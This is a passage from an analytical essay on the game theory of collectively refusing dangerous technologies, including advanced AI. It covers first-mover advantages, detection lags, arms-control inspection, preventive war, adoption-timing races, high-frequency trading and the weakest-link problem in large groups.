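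No amount of patience can sustain refusal once w reaches (R − P)/(D − P). This limit is 0.5 if D is 5, 0.1 if D is 21 and 0.02 if D is 101. So the claim that a first mover could win everything can undermine refusal even among people who think such a win is unlikely. Patience normally supports refusal, but it can also make defection more attractive. With D = 11 and w above 0.4, defecting is worth more to a patient actor than to an impatient one, because the prize lies in the future.

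However, D must be the expected value of the project, including any danger to the winner. If a project that would otherwise be worth 11 a year also has a 15 per cent chance of a disaster worth −42 a year, D falls to about 3, roughly the payoff from joint refusal. A sufficiently patient player then once again refuses unless a breach is almost certain to be decisive. At w = 0.5, for example, the required δ is about 0.67.

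A small chance of a decisive breach also makes trust more important. If that chance is w = 0.1, δ = 0.8 and the loser gets −8 a year after a decisive breach, refusal is still an equilibrium, but the belief threshold rises from 0.14 to about 0.70. An actor that is 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint would then adopt, although it would refuse if no breach could be decisive.

The political scientist James Fearon described the extreme case in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game cannot make them cooperate, because the victim of the first breach cannot retaliate. In the notation used here, w is close to 1. Fearon's conclusion does not hold for every technology that gives an advantage, since the table shows that a moderately patient actor still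 refuses at w = 0.1.

Fearon applied the idea to states that could gain by striking first. Suppose a state wins a war with probability 0.6 if it attacks and 0.4 if it waits for the other to attack. Peace can hold only if the two sides' costs of war, as a share of what is at stake, add up to more than 0.2, the difference between those probabilities. If war costs each side 0.15, neither has a reason to attack under a settlement that gives each between 0.45 and 0.55 of the stakes. If war costs each side 0.08, at least one side has a reason to attack under any settlement.

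He doubted that this logic had caused many wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he did not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack. They had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable settlements, and that other causes then lead to war. A long peace is evidence about the technologies that existed during it, so his point is less reassuring about a new technology.

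### The response lag

So far the others have replied after one year. If their reply takes L years, the defector collects T for all of that time, and refusal needs

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a limit of 0.5, an actor with δ = 0.9 can be trusted to refuse only if the lag is six years or less. At δ = 0.99, the lag can be as long as 68 years. If the others can always catch up eventually, slow detection matters little to patient actors.

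The lag matters much more if the defector can use the time to secure a permanent lead. Suppose that each year of undisturbed work gives the defector a 5 per cent chance of a decisive advantage, with D = 11. After four years w is about 0.19, and after five it is about 0.23, which is above the limit of 0.2. A lag of five years or more therefore rules out refusal at any δ, however patient the actor. At 1 per cent a year, the longest lag that still allows refusal is 22 years. The important comparison is between the time the others need to respond and the time the defector needs to finish. Response time includes both detection and reply, because a state that discovers a breach at once but needs ten years to rebuild a laboratory it had closed is no better placed than one that finds out late.

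A delay in detecting a breach can break a refusal even when the resulting lead is not decisive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that either race or keep pace with advancing safety work. Each firm can hide its new AI systems for a fixed time before releasing them. The effect of this delay depends on three rates: the rate α at which a firm's profits grow as its own capability advances at full speed, the rate β at which they shrink as its rival's capability does the same, and the rate at which safety advances, which is a fraction g of full speed.

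Suppose α is 30 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, g is one half, and there is a constant risk of disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. The firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both pace themselves. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 percentage points, to their annual growth, so both prefer to pace if the risk of disaster is more than 5 per cent a year.

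But if a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm can avoid the risk for a while only if it is ahead and slows down, which means it gives up 15 points of growth, or (1 − g)α. It does so only if the risk is above 15 per cent a year. Between 5 and 15 per cent, both pacing and racing are therefore equilibria, and firms could end up racing even though they would all rather pace.

In the same range, Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can be sustained by a grim trigger, under which both firms race forever after any departure. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Above 15 per cent, the threat is no longer credible because continuing to race would be too dangerous, but pacing can then be an equilibrium without any threat.

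Whatever lead a firm builds in secret is permanent, because both firms race at the same speed once the rival replies. With the rates above and a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium:

| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None: pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% | 8 months |
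| 8% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years |
| 12% | 6.8 years |
| 15% or more | No limit |

The exact figures depend on rates that nobody has measured, so they are less informative than the general pattern. Firms have to detect each other's breaches faster when they believe the technology is less dangerous. The model also assumes that a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until its release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the detection lag by reporting on systems before their release.

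Slow detection can also prevent a race from ending. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two firms that are already racing, each of which can stop for good. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing and raising the risk of disaster for both. If firms detect a stop instantly, both stop by a definite point, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profits from advancing. If detection is too slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually.

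Faster news does not always help, however, if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only much better monitoring restores it.

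### Why inspection is hard to agree

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state can prove that it is complying by opening its territory to inspectors. With enough access, its rivals do not need to trust it.

In one model, a state can secretly invest in a weapon while another state monitors it. Each period of investment costs something and has some chance of success. The monitoring state rewards restraint with better terms in their other disputes, and withdraws the reward if it catches the first state cheating. A deal works if the prospect of losing the reward outweighs the expected gain from arming. The more a weapon would change the balance of power, and the faster a state could build it, the closer the monitoring has to be. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons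 needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra bomb changes the balance less.

If inspection had no side effects, a deal would always be possible in this model, even when the first state could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could reply only slowly. This result differs from the condition with w and D because the two calculations hold different things fixed. In the temptation case, the payoff from refusing is fixed at 3. Coe and Vaynman let the watching state offer more when the temptation is greater, which it can do because an arms race or a war would be worse for both sides. They also compare cheating with having no deal at all. Under perfect monitoring, the watching state learns of a breach immediately and replies no more slowly than it would have without a deal, so signing does not weaken it.

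Their result shows that restraint is possible in principle even with a decisive technology, but only if the rival can compensate the other side year after year and the two sides can divide what they are contesting. A company that expects to take over a whole market may be hard to compensate in this way.

However, inspectors who check that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. If monitoring is too weak, the watching state can't be sure of the other's compliance, but if it reveals too much, the watching state may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. The inspected state, expecting this, won't let the inspectors in. No deal is possible when one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

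The severity of this trade-off depends on what the inspectors have to see. Factories that make nuclear material are large, few and hard to disguise. Turning the material into bombs is quick, small-scale work that could be done at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on that step would need far more intrusive inspection. A state with a free press and privately owned factories also reveals less by admitting inspectors than one whose army runs the factories and keeps order at home.

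Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The documents they use show officials worrying about the trade-off, which is good evidence that it is real. The documents are weaker evidence that it explains why arms control is rare in general, because Coe and Vaynman looked closely at only a few negotiations.

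Advanced AI could make the trade-off severe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a government would have to show both that its known systems lack certain abilities and that it has no secret systems. Proving that known systems lack those abilities could reveal how to build more capable ones, which would help a rival catch up. Proving that there are no secret systems might mean letting rivals track large amounts of computing power across the country.

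### Stopping a defector before it wins

If the other parties detect a breach early but cannot match it in time, they may still be able to stop it by force. This possibility can protect a refusal, because a defector that expects an attack has less to gain, but it can also turn a technology race into a war.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explains why bargaining may fail to prevent such a war. He argues that preventive wars, which states fight to stop a rival from growing stronger, and preemptive attacks, which exploit the advantage of striking first, have the same cause. In both cases, a large, rapid shift in power is coming, and the side that gains cannot commit itself to not using its new strength.

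Suppose that two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 a year. A war now would permanently destroy a fifth of its value, and A would have a 0.6 chance of winning the rest, so fighting is worth 0.48 a year to A. Next year B will have a new technology that cuts A's chance of winning to 0.1. From then on, B will need to offer A only 0.08 a year, because A could expect no more from fighting. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, even if B gives A everything this year, A averages only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.08, or about 0.17 a year, by waiting, so it attacks now.

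Both sides would be better off if B promised A 0.43 a year from next year on. A would average slightly more than 0.48, and B about 0.51 instead of the 0.32 it expects from war. But once B is strong it has no reason to keep the promise, and A knows this. If the shift were smaller, with the technology cutting A's chance only to 0.55, A would average about 0.50 by waiting, and there would be no war.

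Powell adds a separate mechanism that does not require a sudden shift. Deterring an attack costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war that could end the threat to paying this cost indefinitely. Parties to a refusal that depends on permanent readiness to retaliate would face the same calculation.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's account to superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems and states' incentives to hide their strength create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

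*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes, in Fudenberg and Koh's summary, that the United States and China might sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. This threat lowers w. Suppose that a project left alone would have an even chance of a decisive lead worth 11 a year. If rivals can stop more than 60 per cent of such projects in time, w falls below 0.2, and a sufficiently patient actor refuses. If an attack left the defector worse off than P, rivals could stop fewer projects and still deter defection.

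Like any other punishment, this threat works only if rivals can act in time, which here means finding the project and disabling it before the lead matures. A developer that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide, disperse or protect its computers. The threat also has to be believable even though carrying it out might start a wider war. Patell and Guest think a government might accept the risk of nuclear escalation if it saw a threat to its country's survival. That willingness makes the threat more believable but also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

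Researchers disagree about how likely governments are to reach that point. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates of the chance of preventive conflict, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They also cite several sceptics who doubt that a leader could make itself safe enough from retaliation to hold a decisive advantage. If the sceptics are right, w is small and ordinary punishment may be enough. Attacking data centres would then risk a war to prevent a decisive advantage that was unlikely anyway.

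But whether a government attacks depends on what it believes. Patell and Guest mention that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival could therefore mistake a company's product for a state project and wrongly conclude that a breach had occurred.

### Promises by a future winner

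The leading state could instead try to persuade its rivals that it would not exploit a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this "restraint". Unlike refusal, restraint allows the state to build the technology and rules out only using it to threaten the survival of other countries.

They examine the idea with a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The United States first sends a signal. The rival then either attacks, which lowers each side's payoff by c, or waits. If it waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Doing so is worth V to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and it hurts the rival more than a war would.

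In this game, a government cannot show that it is restrained by sending a signal that costs the same whatever happens later, such as spending a large sum now. An aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early attack, because it also expects to gain from conquest later. It will therefore spend whatever a restrained government would spend, and exploit its lead afterwards.

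A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word works better, but it has to be at least as large as V. Damage to a country's reputation is probably smaller than that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest call this difficulty the power shift problem. They add a type shift problem, which is that governments change, and a government that is restrained today may become aggressive when it could achieve dominance.

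Some of Patell and Guest's proposals would put something more tangible at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, with the host agreeing to seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help with conquest. But a dominant state might take the chips back by force, feed its weapons false signs of an attack, or train a new system without the safeguard. Patell and Guest describe the most ambitious versions as speculative and far outside what governments currently consider.

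They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure. In their game, the rival attacks only if the chance of being trampled, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of war. Suppose the loss is five times the cost, so the rival attacks if the chance is above 20 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would exploit it, the chance of being trampled is 24 per cent, and the rival attacks. If a partly convincing signal lowers the last of those figures to 60 per cent, the chance of being trampled falls to 18 per cent, and the rival waits.

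Such promises can strengthen or weaken a collective refusal. A promise that the winner cannot break reduces D, and with it the reason to defect. If D falls from 11 to 5, the limit on w rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The promise also makes losing less frightening, which lowers the belief threshold. But a promise that only reassures rivals might leave D unchanged while removing their reason to attack. That would weaken the threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on and make it safer to defect first.

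## Theory of adoption timing: why waiting together can end early

Many refusals are agreements to wait until a technology is cheaper, safer or better understood, so the important question is when someone will adopt it. Economists have studied the timing of adoption since the early 1980s, mostly using models of two firms that can each install a new production technology. Installation gets cheaper every year, which is a reason to wait, but a firm that waits too long risks its rival moving first. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous technology if the "cost" includes the danger to the adopter and safety research gradually reduces that danger.

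### Dates fixed in advance

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two firms that weigh the falling cost of adoption against the profit they could take from each other. Each firm chooses its adoption date at the outset and cannot change it. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sets out the model's assumptions. Adopting first adds more to a firm's profit than catching up does. A firm's yearly profit is highest when it alone has the technology, lower when both firms have it, lower still when neither does, and lowest when only its rival does. Both firms therefore gain if both eventually adopt, unlike the parties to a collective refusal, who would rather that nobody did.

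Although the two firms are identical, they adopt at different dates, and the earlier one earns more. Once one firm has chosen an early date, the technology is worth less to the other, which picks a later date when adoption costs less. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, found the same staggered pattern even with infinitely many firms.

The later firm, B, has little reason to jump ahead of its rival, A, because A's date is fixed. If A has committed to year 10 and B adopts in year 9, A still adopts in year 10. B gets one year alone with the technology and pays a higher price for it. Steg (2016) points out in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* that if A could react, it would often do better to delay its own adoption after being beaten. B would then have the technology to itself for longer, so jumping ahead would be worth more.

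Hoppe notes that fixed adoption dates are equivalent to an infinitely long delay before firms learn of each other's moves. Such a delay weakens a refusal that depends on punishment, but here it removes a reason to move early, because a firm that adopts first cannot make its rival hold back.

### When firms can react

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), each firm can see what the other has done and respond at once. In a simplified example, the firm that adopts first, even by a day, collects a prize worth 10. The other firm adopts later and nets 2 after its own costs. Adopting first costs 12 today, and the cost falls by 1 a year until it reaches 2 in year 10. A firm that adopts first in year t therefore nets 10 − (12 − t), or t − 2.

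| Year of first adoption | Cost to the leader | Leader's net payoff | Follower's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

If a leader were guaranteed that nobody would adopt before it, it would wait until year 10 and net 8. Without the guarantee, its rival could adopt just before year 10 and net almost 8, instead of the 2 it would net by following. The leader, expecting this, would move slightly earlier still, and so would the rival. Their planned dates would keep getting earlier until year 4, when leading nets 2, the same as following. Neither would plan to adopt sooner than that, because before year 4 each firm would rather be second.

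This is preemption, which means adopting earlier than one would like to avoid being second. Fudenberg and Tirole call the result rent equalisation, where a rent is the extra profit from a favourable position. The prize is still 10 in year 4, but the leader spends 8 to get it instead of 2, which eliminates the whole advantage of leading. Fudenberg and Tirole show that this result holds for two firms but does not generally hold for larger groups.

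The proof is harder than the intuition, because if both firms adopt in year 4, they do worse than either a leader or a follower. Steg checked the result by letting firms move only on fixed dates and then making the gaps between the dates ever smaller. One equilibrium, in which both firms behave alike, approaches the outcome that Fudenberg and Tirole describe, with each firm equally likely to lead. In other equilibria, the firms take turns being the one that may adopt.

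The follower's payoff determines how early the race ends. Suppose the second firm to adopt loses 1 instead of gaining 2, and both firms get zero if neither ever adopts. A firm that leads in year 1 also loses 1, so leading and following are equally good that year. Both firms would have been better off if the technology had never existed, yet neither can safely wait. A decisive advantage for the leader brings adoption forward by hurting the follower in this way, and the larger prize for leading brings it forward further.

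Both firms can refuse forever only if leading never becomes worthwhile. If the cost in the example never fell below 11, a lone leader would always lose at least 1, and both firms could keep refusing. With a minimum cost of 2, a promise to refuse forever would fail even if both firms meant it today, because from year 2 onwards each could profit by breaking it.

### Waiting together as an equilibrium

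Fudenberg and Tirole show that late joint adoption is also an equilibrium if it is worth at least as much to each firm as the best a lone leader could get, which is 8 in the example. People who cite them for the claim that competition destroys patience often leave this out. If adopting together in year 10 is worth 8 or more to each firm, neither can gain by adopting earlier, even though the first to do so would collect the prize. If it is worth only 5, leading is worth more from year 7 onwards, so waiting together until year 10 is no longer an equilibrium.

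In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, joint adoption can be worth so much because, once the cost has fallen far enough, a follower copies immediately and the leader has no time alone with the technology. A firm can profit from leading only by adopting much earlier, at a much higher cost. If both firms wait until the cost falls even further, each may do better than that early leader would have done.

Preemption also remains an equilibrium, so the firms are in something like an assurance game. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, reports that Fudenberg and Tirole gave several arguments for regarding the late date as the reasonable outcome. Firms that trust each other would choose it, but the model does not explain where the trust comes from.

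Steg found further equilibria in which the firms plan to adopt late together but each suspects that the other may move first at any moment. A firm is indifferent between moving and waiting only if the yearly rate at which its rival moves equals the yearly rise in the leader's payoff divided by the gap between the leader's and follower's payoffs. In the example, this rate is 1/(t − 4) in year t. Suppose that adopting together in year 10 is worth exactly 8 and that suspicion begins in year 6. The chance that a given firm would hold out until year 10 is then 2/6, or one in three, and the chance that both would is one in nine. Each firm's expected payoff is only 4, half of what it would get if both waited until year 10.

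### How fast copying protects a wait

Hendricks observes that joint adoption is most likely when the follower does best not to wait long. For example, suppose that adopting together in year 10 is worth 5 to each firm. A firm that leads alone must solve the early problems itself, so it gets only 4, plus 1 for every year before its rival copies. The rival gets 5, minus half a point for every year it is behind. With a six-year delay, the leader gets 10 and the rival gets 2, as in the original example.

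| Years before the rival copies | Best net payoff for a lone leader | Follower's net payoff | Year in which a preemption race would end | Is waiting together an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | Yes, but only just |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | No race: being second pays more | Yes |

Fast copying protects both sides in two ways. It reduces what a defector can win, and it makes losing less frightening, so the race ends later even if trust fails. If the defector gains a decisive advantage, the rival never copies, and the prize keeps growing for as long as the technology remains useful.

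Firms may also gain from adopting together because a technology is more useful when others have it. *Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) combines these network benefits with an advantage for the first adopter. One example is the early web, where each new site made the public more used to buying online, but only one firm could own each desirable address, such as business.com, which sold for $150,000 in 1997. Mason and Weeds find that even with network benefits, firms adopt simultaneously less often than would be best for the two together, because the first adopter ignores the harm it does to the other.

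### When each would rather be second

Firms race to be first only when leading is better than following. In some markets, following is better, so firms try to outwait each other. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

The most common reason is that the first adopter finds out, at its own expense, whether the technology works. Suppose in the original example it works with probability p. If it fails, the leader loses what it paid and the other firm stays out. Leading in year t is then worth 10p − (12 − t) on average, and following is worth 2p. At p = 0.5, the race ends in year 8 instead of year 4. If p is between 0.2 and 0.25, leading in year 10 is still profitable but following is better, so each firm hopes the other will go first. Below 0.2, neither firm wants to lead.

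In Hoppe's own model, which has a similar threshold, a small fall in the probability of success can make both firms better off by turning a wasteful race into a waiting game. Expensive development work can have the same effect, since a firm that enters later with a better product may gain more than it lost while its rival sold alone. *Optimal timing of technology adoption by incumbents* (Huberts, 2016) shows that firms may prefer to be second even when they learn nothing from the leader. If the new product is only slightly better and not a close substitute for the old one, each firm would like its rival to switch and leave the old market to it.

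Data on real markets give some support to both kinds of game. Hoppe reports that Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and deliberately included failed pioneers. They found that almost half of the pioneers did not survive and that later entrants did better on average. Hoppe also describes Genesove's study of American daily newspapers that could adopt offset presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt, which suggests that rivalry had sped up adoption. However, a British study of computer-controlled machine tools found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. None of these technologies gave its first user a lead that others could never overcome.

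Waiting for a rival to go first does not last as long as refusal might. In Hendricks's model, the firms wait longer than is efficient because each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes, but a firm that can go first eventually does. If the technology works, the rival adopts it at almost the same time. A refusal based on doubts that a technology works can therefore end with the first convincing demonstration.

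### Doubts about a rival's ability

Hendricks's main result concerns a different uncertainty, about whether rivals can adopt first. In his model, each firm is either an innovator, which can adopt first, or an imitator, which can copy but lacks the skills or equipment to go first. Each firm knows only its own type.

This breaks the chain of reasoning that led back to year 4. An innovator adopts in year 4 only because it expects its rival to adopt a moment later if it does not. But if innovators always adopted in year 4, a rival that saw the year pass without an adoption would conclude that it was facing an imitator, which never goes first, and could wait for the cost to fall. An innovator therefore has a reason to hold back and pass for an imitator. In equilibrium, two innovators both wait for some time after year 4 and then adopt at random times, with each increasingly believing that the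 other is an imitator. Both are certain to adopt by the date that is best for a lone leader.

The length of the quiet period depends on how likely imitators are and on how fast the gap between leading and following grows. Let q be the probability that the rival is an imitator, and let N be the number of years between the preemption date and the lone leader's best date. If the leader's payoff rises by a per year and the follower's by b per year, the solution is

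quiet period = N × q^((a − b)/a).

In the original example N is 6, a is 1 and b is 0, so a 10 per cent chance of an imitator delays the earliest possible adoption by only 0.6 years. If the follower's payoff rose by 0.8 a year, the same chance would delay it by about 3.8 years. Arbitrarily small doubts do prevent the race from using up all the gains, as Hendricks says, but the formula implies that very small doubts may save very little, and the outcome returns to preemption as q approaches zero. He also cites a similar laboratory game, in which players took the first chance to preempt in only 37 of 662 games.

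The result implies, as Armstrong and colleagues' race model does, that rivals have a reason to keep quiet about their abilities. A laboratory that announces it could build a forbidden technology within months removes the uncertainty about its abilities that lets others wait.

### A race measured in microseconds

Researchers can seldom measure the prize for being first because they rarely see everyone who tried, but stock exchanges are an exception. High-frequency trading firms use computers to react to price changes within tiny fractions of a second. When the price of a futures contract on American shares jumps in Chicago, offers to trade related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. The first firm to accept such an offer can profit from it, unless the trader who made the offer cancels it in time.

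Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the rules of the exchanges. Most exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time. Even if many equally well-equipped firms receive the same public news at the same instant, one order will come first and win the whole profit. Each firm therefore has a reason to become slightly faster than the others, although the news would reach the market almost as soon without the race.

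To measure the prize, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015, for all the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest British companies. Ordinary market records show only successful orders, but these messages also included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which made it possible to see who lost each race. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

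Shares in the hundred largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in those shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth would have lost the winner money one second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

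Other investors pay for these races, because anyone who offers to buy or sell risks losing to a faster trader whenever the price moves, and so offers everyone a worse price. Race profits in the sample were about £42 per £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent, measured by the gap between the prices investors pay and the prevailing market price.

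Trading firms spend part of their winnings on speed, including microwave links between cities, undersea cables and roof space at exchanges. The London data measure the winnings but not this spending, so they cannot show whether the race uses up all the gains, as it does in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, which may mean that the fastest keep a good part of the profit.

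Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would have an advantage only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, firms that had seen the same news would have to compete on price. Firms would therefore gain almost no profit from being slightly faster and have little reason to pay for speed.

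An exchange can make this change because it sets the rules for everyone who trades on it. Traders who lose one race can also enter another a minute later, so no single loss is decisive. Rival states have no such rule-maker, but a government could apply the same principle to companies by issuing licences for a technology only on fixed dates, with no priority for whoever applied first. The dates would have to be far apart. In the original example, if adopting together in year 10 is worth 5 to each firm, yearly licences would not keep firms waiting, because a firm could take one in year 9 and net 7. The last date before year 10 would have to fall before year 7, while leading is still worth less than 5.

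## Theory of large groups: commons, tipping points and the least restrained actor

Most of the models so far have had two actors. But ten states or fifty laboratories may be able to adopt the same technology, and refusal could become harder as their number grows. The best-known account of why groups fail to restrain themselves is about a shared pasture.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes herders who can each put as many cattle as they like on common land. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but destroys grass worth 3 to the group. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, so he gains 0.7 by adding the cow, whatever the others do. But if all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", a rule that the herders accept because it binds all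 of them. He compared it to the law against bank robbery, which does not rely on the robber's conscience.

People who break a norm of restraint may still want a rule that binds everyone. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) quotes a hockey player interviewed after another player's serious head injury. The player thought it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear helmets.

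With two herders instead of ten, each would bear 1.5 of the damage done by their own extra cow, and neither would add one. The economist Mancur Olson made a general argument of this kind in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). According to the summary in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026), people have most reason to contribute to a common good when their own share of the benefit exceeds their cost. That share shrinks as the group grows, so small groups organise more easily, and large ones have to use some form of compulsion.

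Organisation can reverse part of this effect. If the ten herders belonged to two villages of five, and each village decided for its members, the village that added a cow would bear half the damage, a loss of 1.5 for a gain of 1, so both villages would hold back. Schelling shows that replacing the individuals with two equal blocs does not always improve a many-player prisoner's dilemma. The blocs may both prefer restraint, each may want to copy the other or do the opposite, or they may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. An alliance of states could have a similar effect if it controlled what its members did.

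The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied to Olson in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with evidence from communities that had managed shared resources successfully. In Hila's account, she showed that people who deal with each other repeatedly and can talk often reward those who return cooperation. Three of her design principles bear directly on refusal: members know who belongs to the group, can monitor each other easily, and punish breaches with graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeat offences.

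### An extra cow and a decisive breach

Graduated sanctions can work on a shared pasture because the pasture can recover from one extra cow, and the cow's owner will probably still be there next year to pay a fine. They fail against a decisive breach because a small penalty for the first offence cannot outweigh a permanent gain, and there is no second offence to punish more severely.

The parties could apply such sanctions to the steps that lead up to adoption. If a weapon needs special machinery, then a pilot plant, then field tests, they could punish each step before the next one begins. This works only if outsiders can see the steps and the steps have no innocent explanation.

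Monitoring therefore matters more than it does on a pasture, because it has to detect a breach before it is complete. Schelling points out that people can choose to reveal some decisions, such as getting vaccinated, but cannot prove others, such as never having polluted a public pond. A government has the same difficulty proving that it has no secret laboratory.

Membership is also less clear. Villagers know who owns cattle, but more actors can adopt a technology as it becomes cheaper, and the newcomers may never have agreed to refuse it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* contrasts nuclear weapons, which take billions of dollars and years of work, with AI, whose barriers to entry it describes as low and falling.

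Olson's argument about group size applies differently to collective refusal. In a large group, one herder's restraint saves only a little grass for that herder. But if one adopter can end a refusal for everyone, an actor that expects all the others to refuse decides the whole outcome by itself. Each state in a global catastrophe would also bear the whole of its own loss, whereas ten herders sharing a pasture each bear only a tenth of the loss of grass. Adding actors therefore does not necessarily increase the temptation to defect, but it does give each actor more rivals to trust.

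### The least restrained actor

Economists call a shared benefit a weakest-link good if its level depends on whoever contributes least. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with the example of a low-lying island, where each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of shore and the sea comes in over the lowest dike. Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?*, applied the idea to international problems such as smallpox eradication, which could not succeed while the disease survived in even one country.

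Schelling describes problems of collective restraint by the size of the smallest group whose members do better by holding back together than if nobody held back. In whaling, some fleets can gain from observing a quota while a few others ignore it, but not if too many do. If the smallest such group includes everyone, the only agreement worth joining is what he calls "the coalition of the whole". Refusal of a decisive technology is similar, because nine states that refuse completely cannot make up for a tenth that adopts it.

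A technology race differs from the island example in that a state that gains a decisive advantage may profit from the harm it does to others, whereas a landowner who neglects the dike saves some work but gains nothing from the neighbours' flooding. The weakest-link idea therefore explains how much damage one defector can do, but whether anyone wants to defect still depends on how T compares with R.

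Not every refusal is this fragile. If only a small state adopts a new type of drone, larger states may still be better off without it. The weakest-link description applies to technologies that give any adopter a decisive lead or that endanger everyone regardless of who uses them.

For those technologies, the belief threshold applies to the probability that every rival refuses. In the fear case, where the threshold is 0.9, an actor with nine rivals must be 90 per cent sure that all nine will hold back. If their decisions are independent and each refuses with probability r, the condition is

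r⁹ ≥ 0.9, or r ≥ 0.9^(1/9) ≈ 0.988.

It must therefore be about 98.8 per cent confident in each of them. The table gives the required trust in each rival for three thresholds, the lowest of which, 0.11, comes from Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

| Number of rivals | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 11% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 70.7% | 33% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 84.1% | 58% |
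| 9 | 98.8% | 92.6% | 78% |
| 49 | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96% |

With one rival, the trust required varies enormously with the payoffs, but with 49 rivals even the least demanding payoffs require 96 per cent trust in each. So even if two superpowers could easily trust each other enough to refuse a technology, that is little evidence of what would happen once fifty companies could build it.

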